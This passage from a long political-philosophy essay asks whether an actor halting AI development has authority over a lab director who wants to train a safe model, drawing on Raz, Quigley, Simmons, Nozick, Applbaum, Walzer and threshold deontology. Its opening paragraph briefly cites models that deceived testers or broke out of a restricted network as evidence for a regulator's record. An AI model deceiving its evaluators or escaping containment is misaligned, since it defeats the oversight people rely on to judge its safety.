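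A more doubtful assumption is that the director knows how often she and the regulator are wrong. Nobody can build up a record of predicting extinctions the way a weather forecaster can build one up in a few months. The regulator's record would have to be based on lesser failures, such as models that deceived testers or broke out of a restricted network, and success in spotting those might not carry over to predicting extinction. Raz later made it an explicit condition of authority that people be able to know that it exists, and Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticizes his theory on the basis of that condition. If the director can't form a reliable belief that the regulator judges better than she does, she can't use the error rates, even if they are correct.

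Finally, Raz assumed that she has no other information about which of them is likely to be right in a given disagreement. Much of the later criticism concerns this assumption.

### What Raz concedes to the anarchist

The argument from mistakes applies only to people who judge worse than the authority, which is why Raz made an exception for the expert pharmacologist. The same order may therefore bind one laboratory but not another. This is awkward for an actor imposing a halt, because the developers with the best safety teams are the most likely to be exempt, and they may also be training the most powerful models. Mediocre teams that wrongly believe they are excellent will also claim the exemption.

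One could argue that the order still binds the best laboratories because developers need a common limit, however good their judgment is. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, doubts that coordination can create authority of Raz's kind by itself. A tyrant can coordinate people through fear without having any right to their obedience. And if everyone else is keeping to a limit, each person can treat that fact as an ordinary reason to keep to it and weigh it with their other reasons. *Against Raz on authority, autonomy, and rationality* (2019) likewise argues that solving coordination problems does not require a Razian authority. The need for coordination makes no difference in the safe run, because nobody else ever learns what the director did.

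Raz also concluded that states have less authority than they claim. A legal system claims to bind everyone in its territory, experts and novices alike, on whatever it chooses to regulate, and hardly any government could meet the normal justification thesis across that range. A halting actor claims authority over only one question, so it has a better chance of justifying that claim, but its order still covers every developer in the world, including those it can't help.

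In "The Obligation to Obey the Law", also in *The Authority of Law*, Raz denied that people have a general obligation to obey the law, even in a reasonably just state. Luo points out that Raz went further than Wolff and other skeptics by denying even a general moral *reason* to obey. Raz thought that people may adopt an attitude of respect for the law, and that those who do so in a decent state acquire an obligation to obey. But nobody is required to adopt this attitude, and it would be wrong to adopt it in a state like Nazi Germany.

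Raz accepted a narrower duty to support just institutions. It covers the laws that set up those institutions, and it gives people a reason to obey other laws only to the extent that disobeying would set a bad example. If the halting actor were a just institution, the director would have a duty not to undermine it. She could train the safe run without violating that duty, since a breach that nobody discovers sets no example.

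Luo doubts that Raz can defend a duty to uphold a government without also accepting a duty to obey its laws. A regulator would not last long if everyone ignored its rulings. But it could survive one secret breach, so a duty to uphold it doesn't obviously require obeying every ruling.

If Raz is right, Wolff failed to show that authority and autonomy are incompatible. But Raz largely agrees with Wolff's other conclusion, that no state is entitled to the obedience it claims from its subjects. Gur therefore classes Raz as an opponent of *a priori* anarchism, which rules out legitimate authority in principle, but as a moderate *a posteriori* anarchist, who finds that the arguments for a general duty to obey actual states fail.

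This is a large concession for a state. It is a smaller one for a halting actor, which needs developers to have a duty to follow one order but doesn't need them to have a general duty to obey the law. But it must show that its judgment is better than that of the particular developers it wants to stop. Raz and Wolff would still disagree about what some of those developers should do. If a director is a worse judge than the regulator and can't tell which of its rulings are mistaken, Raz would say she has a duty to stop even when the run is in fact safe. Wolff would tell her to consider the regulator's reasons and decide for herself.

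### Quigley's case against deference

Quigley accepts Raz's test of legitimacy but argues that people who apply it consistently would not defer in the way Raz recommends. Laws have to be simple enough for people to follow, so they are predictably wrong in some cases. Someone with no expertise can often spot such a case because of what she happens to know about her own situation. Quigley calls this "accidental expertise."

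In one of Quigley's examples, a government responds to a pandemic by dividing the country into districts and restricting travel between them. A woman lives beside a district boundary, and a relative a few streets away on the other side is ill and can't get proper care. The restrictions are sensible and she knows nothing special about epidemics, so by Raz's test she should apparently defer to the government on where people may travel. Quigley thinks she should obviously cross the boundary. A limit on model size is just as blunt. A director whose training run is one percent over the limit may know that the extra one percent adds no danger.

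Raz had anticipated part of this problem by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. The answer to a long sum may be off by thousands without anyone noticing until they add the figures again. But a tiny mistake can be obvious at once, for instance if the answer is a whole number when exactly one of the figures includes a fraction. People can recognize clear mistakes without redoing the authority's work, so a theory of authority could let them disobey when a mistake is clear and still require them to defer when it is large but hidden.

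Quigley replies that many important mistakes are "suspicious," somewhere between obvious and hidden. A person can see enough to think she should look into the matter but not enough to settle it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised the general public against wearing masks while saying that medical staff needed them. People without medical training could see that this made little sense. Someone with a weak immune system had good reason to investigate further, despite the agency's expertise. But once she investigates and acts on what she finds, she no longer lets the agency's directive replace her own judgment.

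Raz could limit authority to directives that contain no serious mistake a person could discover. Then she would have to investigate each suspicious directive to learn whether it bound her, and exclusion would apply only to matters too minor or ordinary to make anyone suspicious.

Of the hundred runs, the regulator forbids 17 that the director would have carried out, and 15 of these are harmless. Suppose she can show beyond reasonable doubt that five of the 15 are harmless, perhaps because they repeat earlier experiments with minor changes. She does best to carry out those five and defer on the other 12, because she gains five useful models and no additional dangerous run goes ahead. In arguing for complete deference, Raz ruled this out only by assuming that she had no such information.

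Quigley proposes a habit of obedience instead. Commuters drive the same way to work each day without thinking, but they reconsider if they hear that the road is closed. People could obey the law in the same way. When something unusual made them stop and think, they would consider every reason, including those that Raz excludes. They could allow for their own bias by requiring more confidence before they disobeyed. Quigley suggests they might require 75 percent, whereas 51 percent would be enough for someone who trusted herself fully.

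For a halt order, the threshold would have to be much higher. If a dangerous run does 1,000 times as much harm as a harmless one does good, the director should go ahead only if she is more than 99.9 percent sure that her run is harmless. Few developers could honestly claim that, so Quigley's careful director would behave much like Raz's obedient one most of the time. They would act differently in the version of the safe run where she has excellent grounds for her confidence.

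The best reply for Raz concerns who gets to decide that a case is unusual. A director who has spent a year and a lot of money on a model will easily believe that the limit wasn't meant for her, and her competitors will believe the same of themselves. If suspicion is enough to reopen the question, the developers with the most to gain will reopen it most often. The director can guard against this bias by judging the regulator's record before she has a run at stake, and then keeping to that judgment. Quigley answers that a bias strong enough to distort her view of a run would also distort her view of her own expertise. That seems too quick, because colleagues can check a general comparison of track records, and she has less at stake in it than in the fate of a finished model.

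Obeying a mistaken halt order would also usually do less harm than obeying a mistaken order to bomb civilians, which is what a pilot's superiors tell him to do in Quigley's most troubling example. The pilot would kill people, whereas the director would usually deprive the world of a harmless model, which she may be able to train later. That could still be a serious loss if the model would have found treatments for diseases.

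These replies support deference for a director who can't reliably tell when she is an exception, but not for one who can. Quigley reads Raz as committed to the view that such a director should defer even if God told her that a nearly infallible authority had made one of its rare mistakes. It is hard to see how deferring in that case would serve her.

Even when deferring serves the director, it may not follow that the regulator has a right to her obedience. Himma divides the normal justification thesis into two claims, one about when a person has good practical reason to accept somebody as an authority and one about when a state is morally legitimate, and he rejects both. The hundred runs bear mainly on the first claim. They show that a director who ignores a more reliable regulator may be reckless and may wrong the people she endangers, but not that she wrongs the regulator.

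## 1974 to 2010: Consent theorists on why good results do not create a duty to obey

According to John Locke, only the director's own agreement could give the regulator a right to her obedience. He wrote in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent." Locke thought adults are naturally free, meaning that nobody starts out with a right to govern anyone else. People may set up a government over themselves because this "injures not the freedom of the rest," who remain as free as they were.

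By Locke's standard, ten laboratories could agree to limit model size and give a board authority over themselves, but an eleventh that never signed would have no duty to obey the board, however sensible the limit was.

Consent doesn't have to be wise to count, but it must be free and informed, and it can't bind anyone to an immoral arrangement. An actor that can switch off any cluster in the world has trouble getting free consent. Developers may sign because they expect to lose their clusters otherwise, and signing for that reason creates no duty. Wolff thought even a free promise to obey the majority was a kind of slavery, but consent theorists see nothing wrong with a free and limited promise to obey.

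### Good institutions and willing customers

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, based a modern version of Locke's view on the distinction between justifying an institution and showing that it is legitimate. A justification answers an expected objection, in this case the anarchist's objection that every state is either immoral or a bad bargain. To answer it, one need only show that some kind of state people could really set up would be morally acceptable and better than any workable arrangement without a state. Supporters of a halt could argue in the same way against people who think nobody should ever have the power to stop AI development, and the argument might be overwhelming if the risk of extinction is high.

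Simmons defines legitimacy as an institution's right, held against a particular person, to impose duties on her that no one else may impose, to have her carry them out, and to force her if she refuses. Whether an institution has this right depends on its past dealings with her, so a government can be legitimate toward one resident but not toward her neighbor.

Simmons compares states with businesses. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and cheap, and may greatly benefit a town, but it can't enroll a resident who never bought a policy and bill her. He grants that states do things businesses cannot, such as suppressing violence and getting people out of prisoner's dilemmas. But he denies that any kind of usefulness gives an institution a right to the participation of people who don't want to join.

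Simmons lists Raz among the philosophers who use one argument for both justification and legitimacy. The charge needs some care, because Raz's test is about one director and one regulator, not about whether an authority is good for the world. But the test does not require any dealings between the two. On Raz's theory, the regulator could gain authority over the director by hiring better scientists, which from Simmons's point of view is like an insurer acquiring a customer by improving its policies.

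Defenders of a halt might answer that any reasonable developer would agree to it. The political philosophers John Rawls and Thomas Nagel based legitimacy on what reasonable people could accept, and Simmons objects that this relies on the appeal of consent without requiring anyone to consent. The director might be foolish to refuse a good offer for her house, but the buyer doesn't own the house just because she ought to have sold it. Simmons also points out that Rawls counts people as reasonable partly because they are willing to look for shared political terms, so someone who would rather be left alone is unreasonable almost by definition.

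### Which authority?

Arguments from good results also have trouble meeting what Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, called the particularity requirement, which says that a political obligation must tie a person to one political community, normally her own. A duty to support just governments doesn't do this, since it gives her the same reason to support every just government. If her own country were unjust and at war with a just one, her "political obligation" would be to help the enemy. Simmons argues that living in a place doesn't single out its government either. Otherwise, someone who stayed with friends abroad for a month would transfer all her political obligations to that country's government during her visit.

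A duty to support whoever is preventing extinction has the same defect. Suppose two coalitions each order a halt, both on good evidence, and one sets its limit at twice the other's. The director's duty to help prevent extinction doesn't determine which limit she should keep to. If only one actor has the power to impose a halt, a defender could fairly say that she should support that actor. But her duty only requires her to do what helps prevent extinction, and stopping the safe run doesn't help.

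Rawls held that people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions that "apply to" them. Fives (2022) explains in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism* that Simmons thinks this phrase assumes what Rawls needed to prove, that a just institution has authority over a particular person. An actor that orders a halt to AI development can't make the order apply to every developer in the world just by declaring that it does.

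### Nozick's public-address system

The director benefits from the halt even if she never agreed to it, and some philosophers have thought that benefiting is enough to create an obligation. H. L. A. Hart and Rawls each proposed a principle of fair play. On this principle, when people restrain themselves under the rules of a joint scheme, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. The other laboratories have given up their large training runs, and the director may be alive because they did, so it seems unfair for her to go ahead with her own.

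Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example that Simmons discusses at length. The 364 other adults in your neighborhood find a public-address system and set up a program of entertainment. They assign everyone, including you, a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. After 138 days your turn comes. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it, but you would rather have no broadcasts at all than give up a day to them. Nozick thought you plainly had no duty to take your turn. He wrote that nobody can "give people benefits and then demand (or seize) payment," and that a group can't either.

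Nozick considered limiting the principle to people whose benefits from a scheme outweigh the burden of taking part. He still objected that someone might gain only slightly on balance while her neighbors gained a great deal, and he saw no reason why she should contribute as much as they did. Simmons replied that she might owe a share in proportion to her benefit, perhaps an hour of broadcasting instead of a day.

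Simmons thinks the example refutes only a principle that Hart and Rawls can't have intended. Canadians benefit when Americans obey American law, but nobody concludes that Canadians have a duty to obey it. The principle is more plausible if it covers only people who accept a benefit, not everyone who receives one. In Simmons's example, a neighborhood's water is polluted and the residents vote to dig a well. Jones votes against it, refuses to pay and announces that he wants nothing to do with the scheme. Once the well is finished, he takes water from it every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. He has not consented, and could even shout his refusal while taking the water, but he owes his share because he has accepted the benefit.

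On this account, a person accepts a benefit if she tries to get it and succeeds, or takes it willingly and knowingly. Jones could easily have stayed away from the well. The broadcasts, pollution control and national defense are what Simmons calls open benefits, which people can avoid only with considerable inconvenience. Most people who get an open benefit have merely received it. To accept it, they must know that it comes from other people's cooperation, think it worth what it requires of them, and not regard it as an imposition.

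### Survival as an open benefit

A resident who dislikes the broadcasts can shut the window, and one who dislikes a government's protection can emigrate. But nobody can decline the benefit of not dying along with everyone else. The director gets it whether or not she wanted a halt, so her being alive doesn't show that she accepted anything.

Suppose a developer thinks the danger is a fantasy. In her view, she has given up a valuable model and got nothing for it, so she has not accepted the benefit even if the halt saved her life. Simmons allows that such a belief can rule out acceptance even if it is false. The developers who take the danger least seriously therefore have the least reason of fairness to respect a halt. This result is uncomfortable, but a reckless training run is wrong mainly for reasons other than unfairness.

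A director who believes in the danger is in a different position from Nozick's listener, who would rather have neither the broadcasts nor the work. Hardly anyone who thought a halt was keeping her alive would give it up to be free of the limit on her own models. If she wants the other laboratories to stop, knows that they are making a sacrifice to do so, and thinks the halt is worth her own share of that sacrifice, she has accepted the benefit in Simmons's sense. If she then trains her model in secret, she is behaving like Jones at the well. She cannot defend herself by saying that her run is safe, because Jones also took only what nobody would miss.

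So fair play may give some developers a duty to stop even in the safe run. But they would owe it to the other laboratories, not to the halting actor, and only if the halt was a cooperative scheme. Simmons doubts that even democracies are cooperative in the sense this argument requires, because citizens mostly obey out of habit, fear of punishment or a belief that the forbidden act is wrong anyway. Laboratories that stop because somebody threatens to cut their power aren't cooperating either. The argument would be stronger for a halt the laboratories had negotiated among themselves. Simmons later took a stricter view, and Fives quotes him as writing in 2005 that actual consent is the only possible ground of a duty to obey the law.

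Gratitude gives the halting actor an even weaker claim to obedience. Simmons thinks that a debt of gratitude arises only if the benefactor made a special effort or sacrifice and did not act for the wrong sort of reason. An actor that halts AI development to protect its own lead may save the director only as a side effect. Even a real debt of gratitude need not require obedience. Someone pulled out of a river by a stranger owes the stranger thanks, and perhaps help in return, but the stranger doesn't gain a right to tell her what to do.

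### What the director still owes, and what anyone may enforce

Consent theorists think a developer has moral duties even if she has agreed to nothing. Simmons holds that people have natural duties, including duties not to harm others and to do their share for the helpless, whether they live under a legitimate state, an illegitimate one or none. So a developer whose training run might kill people must stop it for their sake, whether or not a state orders her to.

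The director also has reason to respect a good institution. Simmons prefers the view that people should not undermine such institutions and usually have some reason to support them, though he also describes a stricter Lockean view on which people need only leave the institutions alone. On either view, the director must not sabotage the inspectors' computers, but merely declining to take part in the halt does not count as undermining it.

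Simmons adds that if an institution would fail merely because unwilling people stayed out, it has no right to force them in. This principle does not protect a laboratory that trains a dangerous model, even though a single laboratory might be enough to defeat a halt. Training such a model is more than staying out, because it endangers people who never agreed to the risk and who have the same natural freedom as the laboratory's director.

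Simmons also allows that people have an obligation to obey when accepting membership is the only way to carry out some other duty. This exception would not seem to cover a halt, even if tests were so unreliable that no developer could avoid gambling with lives by her own efforts. She could still avoid the gamble by staying below the limit, whether or not she accepted anyone's right to set it. Other philosophers, writing about rescue and wrongful refusals of consent, have tried to show that an emergency can create a duty to obey.

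Locke held that where there is no government, everyone has a right to enforce the law of nature, which forbids people to harm one another, and that a government gets its right to punish from individuals who hand theirs over. Nozick kept this idea. Simmons infers from it that a state that imposed itself by force, with no consenting members, would have neither more nor less right to enforce justice than a group of its subjects. A halting actor that has the means but no one's consent may therefore stop a dangerous training run on the same terms as anybody else.

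Simmons says that even the Nazi government was right to punish rapists, because anyone may restrain a rapist. He also thinks that anyone in an overloaded lifeboat may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to swamp it. The swimmer has done nothing wrong, so by analogy a halting actor could stop a developer who was endangering everyone through no fault of her own. The safe run differs from both cases because the director is harming nobody and her model will not endanger anyone. To justify stopping her, the halting actor would have to appeal to the risk of runs like hers, and Nozick found it hard to say when a risk is enough to justify force.

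A right that belongs to everyone also belongs to the halting actor's rivals, and to the director if the halting actor starts training dangerous models of its own. Locke expected this arrangement to work badly because people favor themselves when they judge their own cases, punish too harshly, and often lack the strength to enforce a just decision. He thought these were good reasons to set up a government by agreement, and they are also good reasons to worry about a company that decides which of its competitors are too dangerous to continue.

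### Hume, Kant and the shortage of consent

Critics often reply that hardly any government has the consent Locke required, and Simmons agrees. In 1979 he concluded that only very few citizens, such as naturalized ones, have political obligations, and twenty years later he wrote that no existing state is legitimate toward even a majority of its subjects. He doesn't infer that all states are equally bad or that people may ignore the law, since they usually have the same reasons to comply at home that Wolff had when visiting Britain.

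If Simmons is right, the director's lack of consent is not a special objection to the halting actor. Unless she has actually consented to her own government, she can't object that she never agreed to obey the halting actor and also hold that her government's AI laws bind her. If she finds it absurd that ordinary governments lack authority, she has to give up the demand for actual consent. She then needs another reason to treat the halting actor differently, such as her lack of a vote.

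David Hume thought the demand for consent was unnecessary. Simmons explains in *Political Obligation and Authority* that, for Hume, social necessity accounts for the duty to obey directly, just as it accounts for other duties that depend on useful conventions. The safe run is a hard case for Hume, because a breach that nobody discovers doesn't damage any useful convention. But a promise broken in secret may do no damage either, and most people still think it wrong. If Hume can explain why breaking the promise is wrong, he may also be able to explain why the director should obey. Consent theorists would answer that someone who makes a promise has at least done something to acquire the obligation.

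Kant's argument is more useful to an actor imposing a halt. He held that people who live alongside one another without a common law threaten each other's security just by doing so, and that each therefore has a duty to enter a state. Simmons answers that those who want protection can form a state without the rest, and that an outsider who respects their rights is a minor threat, smaller than that from evil fellow members. This seems right about a hermit but much less convincing about a laboratory that could kill everyone with one mistake, since cautious developers can't protect themselves from it by halting on their own. If only a universal halt would work, Kant's argument supports a duty to take part in one. But Simmons also objects that a duty to enter some civil society is not a duty to obey the particular state that claims you. Likewise, a duty to join a halt would not be a duty to obey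 whoever has imposed one.

Fives argues that authority can have several grounds, including consent and distributive justice, and points out that Simmons himself once called it a mistake to assume there is only one. If justice can give a government authority, preventing extinction might do so too. Anyone who argues this way still has to explain why that benefit gives a particular actor a right over a particular developer, even a developer who endangers nobody.

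### Applbaum on legitimacy without obedience

Wolff, Raz and Simmons all assume that a right to rule comes with a duty to obey. Applbaum (2010), in *Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey*, argued that it need not. He proposed that legitimacy is a moral power, meaning an ability to change other people's moral position, for instance by taking away a right. A person subject to this power has a liability, meaning that her moral position can be changed, but she doesn't necessarily have a duty to obey the ruler.

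Before the halt order, inspectors who seized the director's cluster to stop a safe run might have wronged her. If the halting actor is legitimate in Applbaum's sense, she can't object after the order that the inspectors are abusing their power, though she may have no duty to stop training. The actor has more than a permission to use force, because its order changes what she is entitled to.

Lefkowitz's *Legitimacy*, a review of the 2019 book in which Applbaum developed his view, describes two kinds of case that support that view. Someone who drives five miles an hour over the speed limit may wrong nobody but still ought to pay the fine. Protesters in a legitimate state may be right both to break an unjust law and to accept the penalty. The safe training run would be like the speeding case, though the penalty might be the loss of a very expensive model.

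Applbaum also argued that duties are conclusive, so a duty to obey a legitimate state would make civil disobedience wrong by definition. Zhu (2012), in *Legitimacy as a Mere Moral Power?*, replies that other considerations can outweigh a duty, as they do when someone breaks a promise to help an injured stranger. A protester could have a duty to obey and still be right to disobey. Zhu also defends Simmons against Applbaum's charge that Simmons made consent part of the concept of legitimacy. The defense succeeds, since Simmons says what rights a legitimate state has and argues separately that only consent could give it those rights.

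Applbaum accepts that subjects of a legitimate authority have a duty not to resist enforcement in certain ways. Zhu takes this as evidence that legitimacy must involve more than a power. The duty resembles the one that Edmundson proposed, so it wouldn't forbid the safe run. Lefkowitz complains that rulers with this kind of legitimacy give their subjects only prudential reasons to comply. The safe run supports his complaint, because a director who knows that nobody will find out has no penalty to fear. The halting actor could enforce its order without wronging her, but it would have no claim on her compliance when she could run the system undetected.

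Saving lives isn't enough even for legitimacy of this kind. In the 2019 book, Applbaum requires a government to protect its subjects' freedom over time and to be a free group agent, his term for a self-governing body that counts those subjects as members and gives them a part in its decisions. People can become members without consenting if membership is necessary for a commitment they cannot give up, and staying alive might be such a commitment. But a halting actor that gave the director no part in its decisions would still fail the test. If it passed, she would probably also owe it obedience. Mikalsen's *Political Legitimacy* (2024) argues that nobody can work out what legitimacy implies without considering what justifies it. In reply, Applbaum's *Legitimacy Revisited* (2024) grants that free group agency ordinarily supports a moral duty to obey.

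## 1974 to the present: Whether catastrophe overrides rights

Even if the consent theorists are right that nobody may rule the laboratory director without her agreement, her right could still have a limit, and most people would expect preventing human extinction to justify overriding it. Nozick, a strict defender of individual rights, left the matter open. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asked whether rights "may be violated in order to avoid catastrophic moral horror" and said he hoped largely to avoid the question.

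Whether catastrophe overrides rights was an awkward question for Nozick because he thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of protecting rights. For example, a mob might burn its way through a neighborhood unless somebody punishes an innocent man for the crime that enraged it. Anyone who wanted only to minimize violations of rights would punish him. Nozick called that attitude a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it, because each person has only one life and gets nothing in return when others sacrifice it for a greater good. If saving enough lives could justify punishing the man, Nozick would have to explain why saving fewer could not.

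An actor that halts AI development often does not need an exception to rights for catastrophes. Nozick, like Simmons, allowed people to use force against even an innocent threat, so the actor may stop a training run that is about to kill people. To justify stopping a safe run, it has to appeal to risk instead.

### Paying the laboratories

Nozick found no principled way to decide how much risk violates a right. A limit on expected harm, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, would be too strict. Defenders of natural rights hold that stealing a penny violates a right, so the limit would have to be a penny's worth of expected harm. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone reaches that limit, so hardly anyone would be allowed to drive to work.

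He also considered letting people take risks if they pay compensation. A developer could pay only the people its model harms, or it could pay everyone it endangers in advance, whether or not any harm follows. The first option fails for extinction because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The second would be ruinously expensive. At a risk of one in 10,000 and only $1 million per life, the developer would owe each person on earth $100, or about $800 billion in total. The remaining option for training runs with a real chance of killing everyone is a ban.

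Bans on risky acts are hard on people who would have done no harm. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Nobody can tell in advance which epileptic drivers will be harmless, but Nozick asked why such a man should "bear the full burden of our inability." The director could ask the same about her safe run. Nozick answered with a principle of compensation, which requires people who forbid an act that only *might* harm others to make up for the disadvantage they impose.

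This principle would entitle halted laboratories to little compensation, if any. Nozick thought you owe nothing to someone you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, or to a manufacturer you stop from using an efficient but very dangerous process. Almost everyone drives, so an epileptic who is barred from driving and has to pay for taxis is worse off than other people, whereas the manufacturer loses only his most profitable option. Suppose a laboratory could earn $10 billion from a model above the limit and $4 billion from one below it. A halt costs it $6 billion but leaves it no worse off than an ordinary business, so whoever imposes the halt owes it nothing. A small firm whose staff can do nothing except train very large models might have a claim, but only for the cost of moving into another line of work.

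Nozick admitted that much depends on how one describes the forbidden act. Russian roulette can be described as a dangerous way of having fun, and training a large model as a dangerous way of running a computer program, something nearly everyone does. If most companies came to depend on training such models, a halt that covered only some of them would start to look like Nozick's example of a ban on epileptics driving.

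Nozick answered the objection that no one should have to pay for doing what they have a right to do by arguing that the right to forbid something may itself depend on paying compensation. If so, an actor that imposes a halt but refuses to compensate the few developers it really disadvantages has no right to stop their training runs when those runs are merely risky.

*The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that Nozick implicitly treated natural rights as restricted, not absolute or even "bounded absolute." A bounded absolute right would presumably hold in every case short of a catastrophe, but Nozick's compensation principle lets people forbid one another's harmless acts even when no catastrophe threatens. The halting actor could therefore rely on the principle without proving that extinction is likely, though a developer who takes rights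 seriously can say that Nozick conceded too much.

Licensing some laboratories is harder to defend than stopping all of them. Nozick imagined many people taking small risks that together endanger everyone. He thought others could band together to stop all of them, but that nobody was entitled to choose which ones could continue. The risk-takers could agree to allot permits by lottery, but each would do better by staying out of the agreement while the rest cut back. An actor that halted AI development but exempted its favorite laboratories, or kept training large models itself, would be claiming the right to choose who continues, which Nozick said no one has.

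### Supreme emergency

The political theorist Michael Walzer (1977) held in *Just and Unjust Wars* that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency," when a country faces a danger that is both imminent and horrifying. His main example was Britain's decision to bomb German cities when it seemed that the Nazis might win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes his later view that nothing less than "the ongoingness of the community" could justify such acts.

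Extinction would end every community, so it is certainly horrifying enough. Imminence is harder to show, because a halt order has to come before anybody trains the lethal model, perhaps years before. Walzer's 2006 preface to the book discusses more distant dangers like this. He rejects preventive war and says armies must respond to the evil people are doing, not the evil they are capable of. But he accepts preventive "force-short-of-war" against a brutal regime whose past aggression gives reason to expect more. His example is the containment of Iraq between 1991 and 2003 through an embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones.

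An embargo on AI chips and inspections of computing clusters would resemble containment, but missile strikes on another country's clusters could start a war of the kind Walzer rules out. Even the milder measures stretch his argument, because it relied on Saddam Hussein's past conduct and most AI laboratories have done nothing comparable. He also warns that people who impose the risks of war on others should not be optimistic about how it will go. He thinks containment failed to prevent the 2003 war partly because the United States had been doing nearly all the work, which is a discouraging precedent for a halt that depends on one actor.

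Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, objects that Walzer bases the rules of war on human rights but gives in to utilitarianism when the rules matter most. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's exception for supreme emergencies as tightly limited and consistent with the value he places on political communities. Either way, the exception is hard to reserve for one's own side, and *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the possibility that an enemy could use it too. A government that expected a halt to leave it at a rival's mercy could declare its own supreme emergency and resume training models.

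### One chance in 8,000

The legal philosopher Michael Moore applied a similar idea to torture in 1989, when he called himself a threshold deontologist. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even if they have the best results, and threshold deontologists agree until enough is at stake. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) explains that on Moore's view one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but torture becomes "permissible or mandatory" if it would save a large enough number. *Deontological Ethics*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Alexander and Moore later wrote together, describes only one other plausible response to catastrophe, which is to accept, with Kant, that people should do justice even if the world perishes.

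Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If a thousand lives are enough to justify torture, why aren't nine hundred? He also points out that a group one life short of the threshold for killing an innocent person could pull someone else into danger, then kill the innocent person to save the whole group. Similarly, an actor that wants to halt AI development could gain the right to do so by suppressing a safety technique and making AI slightly more dangerous.

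Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that whether thresholds are an arbitrary addition depends on a more basic issue about deontology. Cook, in a thesis defending the threshold view, suggests setting thresholds democratically, by appeal to common moral intuitions. That might work for torture, but few people have intuitions fine enough to distinguish a million deaths from a billion. The lack of an exact line does not defeat the view, since some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs makes a man bald. The possibility of cheating is a more serious problem, though a rule that people may not count dangers they created themselves would deal with the simplest cases.

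If everyone were certain to die, the exact position of the threshold would hardly matter, because 8 billion deaths would exceed any figure that anyone is likely to propose. But a halting actor only ever has a probability to go on. Suppose rights give way at 1 million expected deaths. The probability of extinction needed to reach that figure is

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125,

which is 0.0125 percent, or one chance in 8,000. A person could think that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone and still put the risk higher than that. So could someone worried about a physics experiment, or someone who thinks a halt would leave humanity defenseless against the next pandemic. Nearly anyone who claims to see a risk of extinction could override other people's rights, including the rights of people with the opposite fear.

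A lower threshold makes this problem worse. In what the Encyclopedia calls the sliding-scale version, lesser wrongs have lower thresholds, and cutting the power to a cluster is a lesser wrong than torture. Even for torture, the threshold in the standard examples is about a thousand lives. If expected deaths counted toward it, a one-in-8-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would be enough to justify torturing an innocent person. Hardly anyone who accepts a threshold for certain deaths would accept that, which suggests that multiplying tiny probabilities by 8 billion is the wrong way to decide whether a threshold has been met.

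One remedy is to ignore small probabilities. If risks below 1 percent never counted, the halting actor would need evidence for a risk 80 times as high. This brings back Nozick's difficulty, because 1 percent is as arbitrary as any other figure. A minimum applied to each laboratory separately could also miss a large combined risk. Suppose 100 laboratories each have an independent 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone. None reaches 1 percent, but the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. The minimum should therefore apply to all the runs combined. But then the halting actor may stop a laboratory whose own risk is far below the minimum, and the director of the safe run can no longer defend herself by showing that her run is safe.

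The calculation should also include the halt's own dangers. Suppose enforcing it brings a 0.1 percent chance of a war that kills 4 billion people, and that it delays medicines that would have saved another 4 million. Each adds 4 million expected deaths, so the halt must prevent 9 million to save 1 million lives on balance. To do that, it must lower the chance of extinction by 9 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.1125 percentage points, which is nine times the original figure. A halt that merely leads developers to train AI in secret might barely lower the risk, even if the risk is large.

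Both remedies would stop people from overriding rights because of a remote possibility. But they would not protect developers' rights if there were good evidence that a halt would cut the risk by five percentage points, since that would prevent 400 million expected deaths.

### Who declares the emergency

One danger of a halt is that whoever imposes it might misuse their power. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, criticize two common arguments against deferring to the executive in emergencies. Supporters of relaxing constitutional limits hold that greater security makes up for the risk that leaders will misuse their powers. But *Accommodating Emergencies* also cites the Weimar Constitution, which gave the German executive dictatorial powers in an emergency, as the most famous and most unfortunate example of an emergency powers provision.

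Emergency powers can also become permanent. One of the Gifford Lectures describes how Colombia suspended its constitution so often that emergency rule replaced the rule of law as the norm. Emergency powers used to halt AI development would be especially likely to become permanent, because the danger would last as long as anyone could build the computers needed to develop AI.

In the middle of the twentieth century, the political scientist Clinton Rossiter predicted that nuclear weapons would create a "chronic emergency" and turn presidents and prime ministers into virtual monarchs (Frykholm 2012, *Thinking in an Emergency, by Elaine Scarry*). The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry has argued against accepting this, first in a lecture, *Thinking in an Emergency* (1994), and then in a 2011 book of the same title. She told David Johnson of *Boston Review* that governments often falsely claim there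 is no time to deliberate. In her view, people can think in advance and build the results into procedures that let them act very quickly. Surgeons, for example, stay calm in a crisis because they have already rehearsed nine of the ten things they have to do.

Scarry also thinks that emergency powers spread. She argues that presidents who can launch nuclear weapons on their own authority have grown impatient with asking Congress for permission to fight smaller wars. An actor able to shut down every large computing cluster on earth might likewise use that power for purposes other than halting AI development.

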